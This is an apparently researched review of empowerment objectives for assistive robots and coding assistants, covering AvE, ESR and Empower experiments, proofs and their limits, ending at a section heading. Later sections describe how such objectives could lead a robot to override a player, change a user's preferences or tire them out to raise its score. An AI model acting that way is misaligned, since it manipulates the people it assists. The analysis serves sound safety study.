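On a grid, the score is the logarithm of the number of different final states, a shortcut that Salge and colleagues developed for deterministic worlds. The count can miss states that random actions rarely reach. In one of their test cases, random actions lead to one state 91% of the time and to each of nine others 1% of the time. The robot would find about 6.7 of the ten states on average with 100 rollouts, but would almost always find all ten with the 1,000 that Du and colleagues used.

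Counting final states doesn't work when positions are continuous, because every rollout ends somewhere slightly different. Ten rollouts give ten final states wherever they start. Du and colleagues therefore use the variance of the final states instead. This is quick enough to calculate while a person is using the system, but it is only a proxy for empowerment. Using it requires assuming that random noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions.

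The table shows what can happen otherwise. It gives a wheelchair's final positions along a line, in metres from its starting point, when the user's commands are random.

| Situation | Variance of final position (m²) | Potential empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands reliably lead to either of two places, at −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commands reliably lead to any of eight places, evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | 0.43 | 3 |
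| On ice, the chair slides to −2 or 2 at random, whatever the command | 4 | 0 |

The variance ranks these three in exactly the wrong order. The ice scores highly because the variance counts chance results the same as results the user chose, and it increases with distance rather than with the number of options. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave a similar example in the published reviews of *AvE* (2020). Jaywalking has many more possible outcomes than using a pedestrian crossing, so a robotic wheelchair that followed the proxy might choose to jaywalk.

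Du and colleagues compared the proxy with known empowerment values for a pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was upright and low when it had little energy. The researchers left a rigorous study of the proxy to future work.

### The gridworld comparison

Du and colleagues first tested the approach on a simulated person who headed straight for a goal on a grid. Blocks trapped the person, either at the centre of the grid with one on each side or in a corner with two, and only the robot could move them. The robot could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. The goal-inference robots updated their belief about the goal after each of the person's actions. Each condition had 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

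| Robot | Success from the centre | Mean steps | Success from a corner | Mean steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Infers it from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
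| Maximises the variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |

The mean step counts exclude failed trials, which is why the robot that considered every space looks faster than the one with a short, correct list. With 100 trials each, the difference between 55% and 50% could easily be chance. The empowerment robot never failed, but from the centre its user needed almost twice as many steps as with correct goal inference. The robot had no reason to start with the block on the goal's side, which probably explains much of the delay.

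The failures of goal inference were deadlocks. A robot that was wrong or unsure about the goal sometimes moved a block onto it. The person walked up to the block and waited, because they could get no closer. Since the person took no further actions, the robot's belief about the goal did not change, and the block stayed there until time ran out.

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment can uncover a goal it knows nothing about, because the block covering the goal also restricts the person's movement. With a block on one side, the person can occupy four spaces after one step, including the current one, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. Without the block there are five spaces, or 2.32 bits, so the robot moves it away. The variance proxy for empowerment is less accurate, and Du and colleagues report that it occasionally led the robot to block the goal.

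A better goal-inference robot might also escape. A person who stands still beside a block gives evidence about their goal, since someone with a goal elsewhere would have walked away, but the robot can use this only if its model of the human includes waiting. It could also ask the person. One NeurIPS reviewer asked exactly how the paper's goal-inference robot updated its probabilities. The paper did not explain this, so it is hard to tell how strong a competitor that robot was.

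### The Lunar Lander study

Du and colleagues then tested the variance proxy in the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, with the landing site chosen at random. They built on the "copilot" that Reddy, Dragan and Levine described in 2018, which changed the player's command only when it estimated that another would do considerably better. The copilot received the player's last 20 commands but not the location of the landing site. Its reward depended on landing at the site. In one version, the reward also included a bonus of 0.001 times the variance of the craft's final position over ten random rollouts.

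Both copilots could learn to guess the landing site from the player's commands, because that would help them earn the landing reward. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the method therefore seemed to combine help towards a goal with help that ignores goals. The study shows what the empowerment bonus adds to such a copilot, not how empowerment compares with explicit goal inference.

The researchers began with simulated pilots, each with a different defect. The table gives the percentage of successful landings.

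| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random mistakes, which did worse with the ordinary copilot than with no copilot. It made almost no difference for the pilot that kept repeating itself.

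In the user study, 20 people aged 21 to 49 practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot. Half the participants started with each version, and nobody knew how the two differed. Both copilots had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats itself, and they kept learning as each participant played. The average success rate was significantly higher with the bonus (33%, standard deviation 7) than without it (17%, standard deviation 9), and the difference was highly significant. Two thirds of landings still failed with the bonus, and the study had no condition in which people flew alone.

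The copilot with the bonus learned to slow the craft and keep it steady, although its reward had no term for speed or balance. A craft that is falling fast probably lands in about the same place whatever the commands, so random rollouts from that state end close together, while rollouts from a slow, upright position can spread out. Participants' comments suggest that this steadiness took away some of their control over the sideways engines, but that most of them could work with it.

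On a seven-point scale, agreement that the copilot had made parts of the task easier rose from 5.55 to 6.4, a statistically significant increase. Agreement with "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement" rose from 3.6 to 4.7, but this increase was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The evidence that people landed more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that they felt more in control, which empowerment is supposed to increase.

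When the empowerment bonus (c_emp) was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft that has landed can no longer go anywhere, so its potential empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, and a copilot rewarded only for empowerment would never let the player land. The landing reward has to outweigh the bonus, and in this task that reward relied on the designers knowing that players wanted to land.

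### When goal inference is the better choice

Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better than empowerment when the robot can infer the goal accurately, as with a short list of possible goals that includes the right one. They recommend empowerment when the list is long or may not include the right one, or when helping with the wrong goal is too risky.

We can use their results from the centre of the grid to estimate roughly how reliable the list has to be. Suppose we count a failed trial as 20 steps, perhaps because the person has to call a carer. With two candidates, goal inference takes 2.57 steps on average if the goal is on the list and 0.55 × 3.3 + 0.45 × 20 = 10.8 if it is not. Empowerment takes 4.8 in both cases, so goal inference is better only if the list includes the goal at least 73% of the time. If we count a failure as the full 1,000 steps, the figure rises to 99.5%.

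Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment would resolve the deadlocks, and they propose hybrid methods as future work. A robot using a hybrid method could infer the goal while the person's actions provide evidence about it, and start clearing the space around the person when the actions no longer do.

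## Learning an empowerment objective from experience

AvE estimates a person's control by simulating random actions from the current state. This works on a small grid, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state, and the random actions must happen to reach the states that matter. ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations) needs no simulator. It learns from recorded experience how much each of the person's actions changed what happened afterwards, and it rewards the robot for increasing that effect.

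### Why simulation fails in large worlds

Calculating potential empowerment exactly requires considering every possible sequence of actions. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by the number of available actions (*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, 2026). With six actions, there are 7,776 five-step sequences and about 60 million ten-step sequences. The robot also has to repeat the calculation for each state, and the number of states grows quickly as blocks are added. On a 5 × 5 grid, two blocks can be arranged in 300 ways and ten blocks in about 3.3 million.

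Random rollouts are also more likely to miss rare states that take longer sequences of actions to reach. Suppose a cook can serve a soup only by performing one particular sequence of ten actions, and only if the robot has brought a plate. The chance that 1,000 rollouts include that sequence is about 1 in 60,000, so the estimate would almost certainly be the same with or without the plate, and the robot would have no reason to bring it.

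A robot without a simulator could learn a model of how the world responds to actions, but the model's errors accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets every step of a ten-step rollout right only 60% of the time, and every step of a fifty-step rollout only 8% of the time. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an earlier method of this kind also needs data on many different action sequences in the regions where empowerment is high, and that such data are harder to collect in larger environments.

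### What ESR records and learns

Each record ESR uses contains a state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and a later state g from the same run. With γ = 0.9, g comes about ten steps after s on average. The records contain no goals or rewards, and ESR makes no assumption about how the person chooses actions. But the robot must observe those actions, which is easy with a joystick and harder with glances or gestures.

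From these records, neural networks learn three representations, each of which is a list of numbers (100 in the gridworld experiments):

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the situation, including what the person just did.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the same situation without the person's action.
- ψ(g) represents the later state.

ESR compares a situation with a later state by taking the inner product of their lists: it multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results. Training makes the inner product high when the later state followed the situation and low when it came from a different record.

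The training task is a matching exercise. The system takes N records and tests how well each situation picks out its own later state from all N, and how well each later state picks out its own situation. If xᵢ stands for the i-th situation and yᵢ for its later state, the score is

L = Σᵢ [ log( exp(xᵢᵀyᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢᵀyⱼ) ) + log( exp(xᵢᵀyᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀyᵢ) ) ]

Each fraction is the probability of a correct match and has the same form as the Boltzmann model, with the inner product replacing β times the Q-value. Researchers call this a contrastive loss, although here training maximises it, once with φ as x and once with φ′ as x.

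Suppose two records begin in the same state. In one, the person pushes left and the hand ends up at the water. In the other, they push right and it ends up at the tea. If all four inner products are equal, every fraction is 0.5 and L = 4 ln 0.5 = −2.77. If the correct pairs have an inner product of 2 and the incorrect ones 0, every fraction is 0.88 and L rises to −0.51. Only φ can achieve this if the robot's action was also the same in both records, because φ′ then gives both situations the same list of numbers and its L cannot exceed −2.77.

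### Why the difference measures influence

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a known property of this loss. Once training has converged, the inner products equal

φ(s, a_R, a_H)ᵀψ(g) = log[ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g) ] − log C₁

φ′(s, a_R)ᵀψ(g) = log[ P(g | s, a_R) / P(g) ] − log C₂

where P(g) is how common the later state is in the data as a whole, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. P(g) appears because a common later state is also often a wrong answer in the matching exercise. The network therefore improves only by learning how much more likely than usual that state is after a given situation.

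Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels P(g):

(φ − φ′)ᵀψ(g) = log[ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R) ] + log(C₂ / C₁)

Apart from the constant, the difference between the two inner products measures how much more likely the person's action made the later state. Suppose the hand reaches the water with probability 0.8 after a left push, and with probability 0.4 when the push is unknown. If the hand is at the water in 10% of the data, the inner products (without their constants) are log 8 and log 4, so the difference is log 2, or 1 bit. If the hand is there in 20% of the data, they are log 4 and log 2, and the difference is still log 2.

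The robot has to average over everything that might happen. Suppose the person pushes left half the time, a left push leads to the tea 20% of the time, and a right push always leads to the tea.

| Push and result | How often it happens | Probability of the result, given the push | Probability without knowing the push | Term (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, water | 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1.00 |
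| Left, tea | 10% | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.58 |
| Right, tea | 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.74 |

The weighted average, 0.61 bits, is the mutual information between the push and the result. Because the average uses the person's real pushes, ESR measures effective empowerment, not potential empowerment.

### The reward and the training loop

The robot's reward is the difference between the two inner products:

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R))ᵀψ(g)

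Training repeats three steps:

1. The person and the robot act together, and the system stores what happened.
2. The system improves φ, φ′ and ψ with the contrastive loss.
3. The system improves the robot's policy by reinforcement learning, with r as the reward.

The constant log(C₂ / C₁) stays in the reward, but adding the same amount to every step does not change which policy is best, provided the robot cannot influence the number of steps. If a task ended as soon as the person succeeded, a positive constant would reward the robot for delaying success, and a negative one would reward it for ending the task early.

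The robot learns by trial and error with the person present, which the paper lists as a limitation. Each experimental run with a simulated person took 5 to 10 hours on a graphics processor. A real user would have to work alongside a robot that at first acts more or less at random.

### Gridworlds with more blocks

ESR's designers first tested it in the gridworld from *AvE*, which had two blocks, and in new versions with five, seven and ten. They compared ESR with AvE, a reward-inference method, Du and colleagues' goal-inference robot, and a robot that acted at random.

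With two blocks, ESR and AvE earned similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. With five or more, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than the random robot. The goal-inference and reward-inference robots also failed on the harder versions. The paper does not examine why AvE failed, but a robot can do worse than chance if a poor estimate leads it to repeat the same unhelpful move, whereas a random robot moves blocks out of the path about as often as it moves them into it.

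### Overcooked

The second test used Overcooked, the two-player cooking game in which Laidlaw and Dragan had tested their model of people's habits. The simulated person picks up ingredients and cooks them, and the robot moves ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The researchers used three layouts. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a separate area, and some stations are closer to one player than to the other. Coordination Ring has a ring-shaped passage where the players can block each other. Cramped Room is a single small space with little room to pass.

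The reward-inference robot used IQ-Learn, which learns Q-values that reproduce the person's behaviour, then recovers the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. The table shows the mean reward with each robot.

| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
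| Cramped Room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

Reward inference did no better than a robot acting at random in the first two layouts and much worse in the third. AvE never beat the random robot. Since neither baseline gave useful help, beating them is weak evidence that ESR is good. The random robot is the more informative comparison, and ESR beat it by 21%, 40% and 32%.

These gains are encouraging, but two more comparisons would have made them easier to interpret. Comparing ESR with a robot that stood still would have shown whether ESR was better for the person than no help, and comparing it with a robot trained on the game's true reward would have shown how much room for improvement remained.

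The results also don't show that empowerment beats reward inference in general. IQ-Learn can fit a very flexible reward function, and the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe is worst for such functions. In Overcooked, a short list of goals such as "fill this pot" or "fetch a plate" would probably cover most of what the person is trying to do, but the researchers did not test a robot with such a list there.

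In one example from Coordination Ring, the trained robot waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full and finishing it might have produced a soup sooner. This makes sense under ESR's objective, because the person's action has a larger effect on the future if the robot's next move depends on it.

No real person took part in any of the ESR experiments. The simulated person in Overcooked was a neural network that Laidlaw and Dragan had trained to imitate recorded human play. It made some of the mistakes people make, but it couldn't get tired, object to the robot or learn what the robot was likely to do next.

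### Two ablations

An ablation removes one part of a method to find out how much it contributes. ESR's designers ran both of theirs in the gridworld.

In one experiment, they left the robot's action out of φ and φ′. The definition of effective empowerment doesn't require the robot's action, but learning was much worse without it, especially with many blocks. They suggest that including it makes the estimate less noisy and the matching exercise easier. Suppose the robot sometimes opens a door on the left and sometimes one on the right. A person's push to the left then has very different results depending on which door is open, and a network without that information has to average over both cases.

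In the other, they trained a greedy robot that considered only the immediate reward. It did far worse than the standard one, which discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Clearing a path often takes several moves, and the early ones may not increase the person's influence. If the gain is 1 bit per step, starting after three moves, the first move has a value of 0 for the greedy robot and 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 7.3 for the standard one.

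The researchers also derived a version of the reward that does not depend on a randomly drawn later state, which should reduce noise. This version requires the representations of later states to follow a normal distribution, and it worked less well in practice.

### Stopping where the user has a choice

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a person types. They start from the observation that much of a program is predictable. Typing a predictable line gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that line and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant on the longest continuation that satisfies

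−log π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The language model π̂ estimates how likely the continuation is, and the designer chooses the threshold η. With logarithms in base 2, the rule keeps adding tokens as long as their combined probability stays above 2^(−η).

Suppose the next six tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1. Their combined probability is 0.89 after four tokens, 0.54 after five and 0.054 after six. The assistant learns to write four tokens when η = 0.32, which sets the limit at 0.80, and five when η = 4, which sets it at 0.0625.

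The training data were 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution. The method needs no feedback from users, only text that a person has written, although here a language model wrote the solutions. Ellis and colleagues then used language models in place of a human programmer on 554 test problems. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, Empower solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% for the best baseline. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over one type of baseline, but in the paper's tables only one of the three assistant models comes close to that.

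Unlike ESR, Empower was tested with real users. Eighteen people worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was Empower with η = 4, and the other was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
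| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The reported p-value for the preference for Empower is 0.015, which matches a one-sided test with 14 of 18 participants preferring it. A two-sided test would give 0.031. The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, participants accepted fewer of them, about 17 on average compared with about 21 from the other assistant.

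People clearly liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less at a time. They might have liked any assistant with fewer and shorter suggestions just as much, so the study can't show whether they liked this one because it stopped at the right places. The paper also does not report whether participants got further with their programs.

### How far Empower departs from the definition

Ellis and colleagues justify the rule with a chain of approximations:

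I(next token; future text) = H(next token) − H(next token | future text) ≤ H(next token) ≈ −log π̂(next token)

They consider the effect of a single token on the text that immediately follows, whereas ESR covers effects many steps ahead. They replace mutual information with an upper bound, the entropy of the next token, and estimate this entropy from one example, using a language model in place of the person.

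For text, the upper limit is quite accurate. A token usually stays in the program once someone has typed it, so the future text reveals the token and H(next token | future text) is close to 0. But this also means that any unpredictable typing counts as influence, including a spelling mistake or an arbitrary variable name.

For a robot arm, the upper limit could be far above the user's actual influence. Random pushes on the unplugged joystick, for example, have an entropy of 1 bit but no influence. An arm that used Empower's rule would treat a tremor as a series of important decisions and leave them to the user. The same rule could be useful for a user with steady control, because the arm would carry out the part of a reach that is the same for both cups and stop where the paths separate.

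The rule also doesn't measure whether a suggestion increases the person's later influence, as ESR's reward does. It relies on the assumption that the programmer has a meaningful choice wherever the text is hard to predict.

### No test yet on a physical assistive robot

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of learned empowerment on a physical robot that assists a person. Fu and colleagues, *Legible Shared Autonomy* and *Assistron* all report 2026 studies with physical robot arms, but those robots inferred goals or intended movements. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (2025) applies human empowerment to robots that move through crowds, but uses it to score how much they restrict people's movement, not as an objective that a robot learns to maximise.

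Recent work on learned empowerment has focused on single agents in simulation. Ji, Lin and colleagues trained agents to seek states from which they could carry out many different skills. In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, their agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. The researchers measured empowerment only as control over the agent's inventory. If they had included its health, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to harm itself. The designer of an assistive robot would similarly have to choose which parts of a user's life to include.

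*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment entirely from stored data. This could spare users the trial and error that ESR requires, although the researchers did not test it on assistance. They criticise estimators, including ESR's, that measure only what an agent currently does, because their estimates can be far below the maximum, as in the case of the wheelchair user who always went to the kitchen.

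Garg and colleagues judged their empowerment estimates by whether they looked sensible, because the true value is too hard to calculate in their continuous environments. In a simulated maze, estimated empowerment was highest at junctions and low in dead ends. They also tried a contrastive estimator similar to ESR's, and it captured the broad pattern but was noisy.

In a simulated robot arm task, estimated empowerment rose as the gripper grasped a block and fell once the arm had lifted it, because the gripper then had to stay closed to keep control of the block. If the same holds for people, a user holding a cup would have lower estimated empowerment than one whose cup is still within reach on the table, and a robot that maximised this estimate might be slow to help a user pick up a cup.

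## Which errors empowerment avoids and which it inherits

AvE and ESR don't estimate θ, so they can't settle on a wrong value of it. They can still fail the person they assist, because someone can have control over the future without getting what they want. The robot also has to estimate that control from the person's abilities or behaviour, and its estimate can be wrong.

### When more influence means more reward

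*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves a theorem that connects ESR's objective to the person's reward:

√E ≤ (β / e) · J

The person's average reward J, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least (e / β)√E, where E is their effective empowerment in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats) and e is about 2.72. If β = 2 and E = 0.25, J is at least 0.68. If β = 10, the same E guarantees only 0.14, although the actions of a more reliable person (higher β) usually carry more information.

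The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational.
- The possible reward functions favour no state over any other, and J is an average over all of them.
- The person and the robot can reach every state.
- The horizon is very long, which means that γ is close to 1.

The first step of the proof relies on the long horizon. A single push has almost no effect on where the person will be in the distant future, but it can reveal their reward function, which determines where they will spend their time. So the push can't carry more information about the distant future than about the reward. The second step uses the Boltzmann model, in which someone for whom all actions are worth about the same acts almost at random. Random actions reveal nothing, so a person whose pushes reveal a lot must have something valuable within reach.

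The guarantee therefore shares assumptions with reward inference. ESR's algorithm doesn't assume the user is rational, but the guarantee does, so it doesn't cover the user who believes the controls are reversed. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function never changes. If someone wants water today but will want tea next month, today's push is weak evidence of where they will end up.

The other assumptions are demanding too. The proof assumes that a person is equally likely to value any state, but most people are more likely to want their soup in a bowl than on the floor. The paper notes that for less even rewards, the objective needs a correction that favours the states people are more likely to value, and a designer can't supply that without knowing something about what people want. The proof also treats the distant future as independent of the present, which is false when something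 can't be undone, such as eating a meal or breaking a glass. Finally, the theorem holds only for "sufficiently large" γ, but the paper doesn't say how large. The standard robot in the experiments used 0.9, which corresponds to about ten steps.

Because J is an average over all reward functions, the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular user. A higher guaranteed minimum doesn't ensure a higher average reward either. With β = 2, suppose that steadying the cup gives the person E = 0.09 and an average reward of 0.9, while clearing the table gives them E = 0.16 and an average reward of 0.6. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees average rewards of at least 0.41 for steadying the cup and 0.54 for clearing the table. A robot that maximises E would clear the table, despite the lower average reward.

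### Control over things that don't matter

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues study an agent with a set of skills, each a complete way of behaving, such as "go left". The agent learns what each state is worth, then picks the skill with the highest average reward. They prove that if the world has a finite number of states and the rewards favour none of them, the agent's average reward is at least about half the information, in nats, that its choice of skill carries about the future state.

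An arm that reliably reaches either of two cups has 0.69 nats of empowerment, so the guaranteed reward is 0.34, while the true average is 0.80 on the paper's reward scale. In small test worlds, the guarantee was closest to the true value when the agent had firm control, and the gap widened as the number of options grew.

Even in such simple worlds, more control can mean less reward. Suppose one arm always brings whichever drink the user chooses, water or tea. Another arm also offers juice, but it brings the chosen drink only 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The two-drink arm gives the user 1 bit of control and the three-drink arm 0.66 bits. If the value of each drink to the user follows a standard normal distribution, choosing the favourite yields an average value of 0.56 with the two-drink arm and 0.59 with the three-drink arm, so the user does slightly better with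 less control. Ji and colleagues construct a similar example and conclude that their guarantee can't rank situations.

The mismatch can be much larger when people care about some differences more than others. Ji and colleagues prove that skills can carry any amount of information and still be worth nothing if the rewards vary only in ways the skills don't affect. For example, a robot might offer the user either a choice of eight positions for a cup, which is 3 bits, or a choice between a hot drink and a cold one, which is 1 bit. An empowerment objective would favour the choice of positions, but a user who cares only about temperature would gain nothing from it.

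Continuous positions cause a similar problem. Ji and colleagues construct worlds in which many skills each lead to a different point in a tiny region. The information grows with the number of points, but if neighbouring points have similar rewards, all the skills are worth nearly the same. A thousand distinguishable positions within a millimetre of each other would count as about 10 bits, ten times as much as the choice between water and tea.

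For assistive robots, these counterexamples matter more than the guarantee, because real robot arms move through continuous space and users' preferences are uneven. A designer can avoid the counterexamples by deciding which differences between states count, but that decision is a judgement about what users might want. The proofs are about an agent's control over its own future, and applying them to a robot that assists someone else would take further work.

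### When the goal changes

A robot that assumes a fixed θ can keep pursuing a goal the user has abandoned. AvE avoids this because it calculates the person's options from the current state and keeps no record of earlier pushes. If it has kept both cups within reach, the user can change their mind at any time. But it doesn't help the user steer towards either cup.

ESR doesn't store an estimate of the goal either, but it learns its representations from what the user did in the past. Suppose the arm always goes to the cup the user chooses, and the user chose water in 90% of the stored records. ESR's reward for a choice is the logarithm of how many times more likely the choice made the result. The reward is log₂(1 / 0.1) = 3.32 bits when the user chooses tea and 0.15 bits when they choose water.

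If the user now starts choosing tea 90% of the time, the old representations give an average of 3.0 bits per choice, although the correct value is still 0.47. The robot will overrate this choice compared with others it could offer. Once the system has learned equally from as many new records as old ones, the estimate falls to 1 bit, which is still about twice the correct value. The system could discard old records sooner, but its estimates would then rest on less data, as with a forgetting factor in reward inference.

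This error is probably less harmful than locking in to a goal, because it distorts how much the robot values a choice without committing it to one of the drinks. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports no experiment in which the person's goal changes, so how quickly ESR recovers in practice is unknown.

### Why slips can count as influence

Suppose a user operates a two-way switch, and pressing up always brings water while pressing down always brings tea. The information between the press and the drink is

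I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where A is the press and S is the drink. The drink reveals which way the user pressed, so H(A | S) = 0 and the information equals H(A), the entropy of the presses. In general, it can never exceed H(A), so a user whose actions vary little can't have much effective empowerment.

| User | Effective empowerment (bits) | How often they get the drink they want |
| --- | --- | --- |
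| Presses at random | 1 | 50% |
| Always wants water, slips 35% of the time | 0.93 | 65% |
| Always wants water, slips 12% of the time | 0.53 | 88% |
| Wants water 90% of the time and tea 10%, never slips | 0.47 | 100% |
| Always wants water, never slips | 0 | 100% |
| Wants each drink half the time, never slips | 1 | 100% |
| Wants each drink half the time, but believes the switch is reversed and so presses the wrong way 88% of the time | 1 | 12% |

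Potential empowerment is 1 bit in every row because the switch offers every user the same two options. Effective empowerment depends on the user, but it counts slips as influence, so the user with the tremor scores almost as high as someone who deliberately alternates between drinks. If the robot learned to ignore this user's slips and always brought water, the score would fall from 0.93 to 0, even though the user would always get the drink they want. These figures follow from the definition of effective empowerment. The ESR experiments did not test such a case.

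A longer horizon reduces the problem. Suppose a user is equally likely to want water or tea, keeps the same goal throughout and can correct any slip. A slip then has no lasting effect, and a press carries information about the distant future only through what it reveals about the goal. A press reveals 0.47 bits if the user slips 12% of the time and 0.07 bits if the user slips 35% of the time, so the steadier user now scores higher. But the horizon has to be long compared with the time it takes to correct a slip, and ten steps may not be enough for someone who needs several attempts.

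The last row of the table covers a user with a false belief. A robot that infers goals becomes certain that this user wants the opposite drink and helps them get it. An empowerment robot doesn't draw that conclusion, because swapping the labels of the two presses leaves the information unchanged. But for the same reason, it can't detect that the user keeps getting the wrong drink.

### Users who can't do everything the robot assumes

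In *AvE*'s gridworld experiments, the robot assumed that the person could move into any free neighbouring space. Suppose a robot has time to clear only one side of a room, which would open up eight places on the left or four on the right, and the wheelchair user cannot steer left. If the random rollouts include left turns, the robot estimates 3 bits of empowerment for the left side and 2 for the right, so it clears the left side, which is useless to this user. A designer could remove left turns from the simulation, but would first have to know that the user cannot make them, as with the choice sets in reward inference.

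ESR learns from what the user does, so it doesn't count turns they never make. In this example, it would estimate that the user has more influence on the right, if they go to different places there. This is an advantage over AvE for users with unusual disabilities.

The same property makes ESR depend on the user's present habits. If a stroke patient does everything with the stronger hand, the records will show the weaker hand having almost no effect on what happens. A robot trained on them is unlikely to set up tasks for the weaker hand, even if practice could restore some of its use. The robot might learn the benefit by trial and error, but only if recovery happened within its time horizon.

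Weak or biased control causes subtler errors. The user in an earlier example finds it hard to push left, and pushes right 60% of the time when they want water and 90% of the time when they want tea. If they want each drink equally often, they push left 25% of the time. When left always brings water and right always brings tea, their pushes carry 0.81 bits about the drink they will get but only 0.09 bits about the drink they want. By ESR's measure, this user would have plenty of influence, yet about a third of their drinks would be wrong. A robot that had recorded their push rates for each drink could do better by inferring the goal over several pushes.

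### When the robot can change the user

Carroll and colleagues showed that a robot can earn a higher reward by feeding a user until they prefer to be fed. A robot using AvE gets no direct reward for such a change, because potential empowerment depends on what the person could do, not on what they want. AvE would also discourage the feeding itself, because a person being fed no longer controls the spoon. The robot would probably hold the plate steady instead, if it could.

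AvE would also favour self-feeding for the stroke patient if it assumed that the patient could move the spoon. Reward scores alone could not separate these two cases, but empowerment does, because it assigns value to the person's control of the spoon whatever their preferences are. Most people would agree with both results, but they might disagree if the user were exhausted and had asked the robot to feed them, because the objective does not account for that request.

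ESR's objective depends on how the user behaves, so it can reward the robot for changing what the user wants. Suppose a user always chooses water, which gives them an effective empowerment of 0 in every session. Suppose also that if the robot once brought tea despite their choice, they would come to like both drinks equally and choose each half the time. The session with the unwanted tea would score 0, but every later session would score 1 bit. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the robot has an incentive to influence the user.

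Fatigue can also raise a user's score, even if their preferences stay the same. If a user who always wants water becomes tired and slips 35% of the time instead of 12%, their score on the switch rises from 0.53 to 0.93 bits. The objective doesn't distinguish a user who has gained options from one who has become less predictable, so over a short horizon a robot could score higher by tiring the user out. It would have to discover this by trial and error, and whether a real system would do so is an open question.

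### Goals that close off options

Many ordinary goals leave a person with fewer options. A wheelchair user who can reach eight places has 3 bits of potential empowerment. Once they are in bed and need help to get out, they can reach only one place, so it falls to 0. A robot that maximised potential empowerment would have a reason to delay bedtime. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls this conflict perhaps the main safety risk of the approach. It gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer options for holidays, and says that assistive robots should not stand in the way of such choices.

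On Ji and colleagues' grid with walls, potential empowerment was highest at the openings, where a small choice leads to very different places. In another of their grids, an agent that maximised it fetched a key that unlocked more of the grid, then went to the middle and stayed there. These results indicate that a robot with this objective would tend to steer the person towards similar positions. Fetching the key is useful, but waiting in a doorway does little for a user who wants to be at the kitchen table.

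The Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of landing had the same problem. ESR should be less prone to it when the user leaves options unused, because it does not count places the user never visits. If the user does use many options, ESR could still favour keeping them away from bed.

### What the robot has to observe

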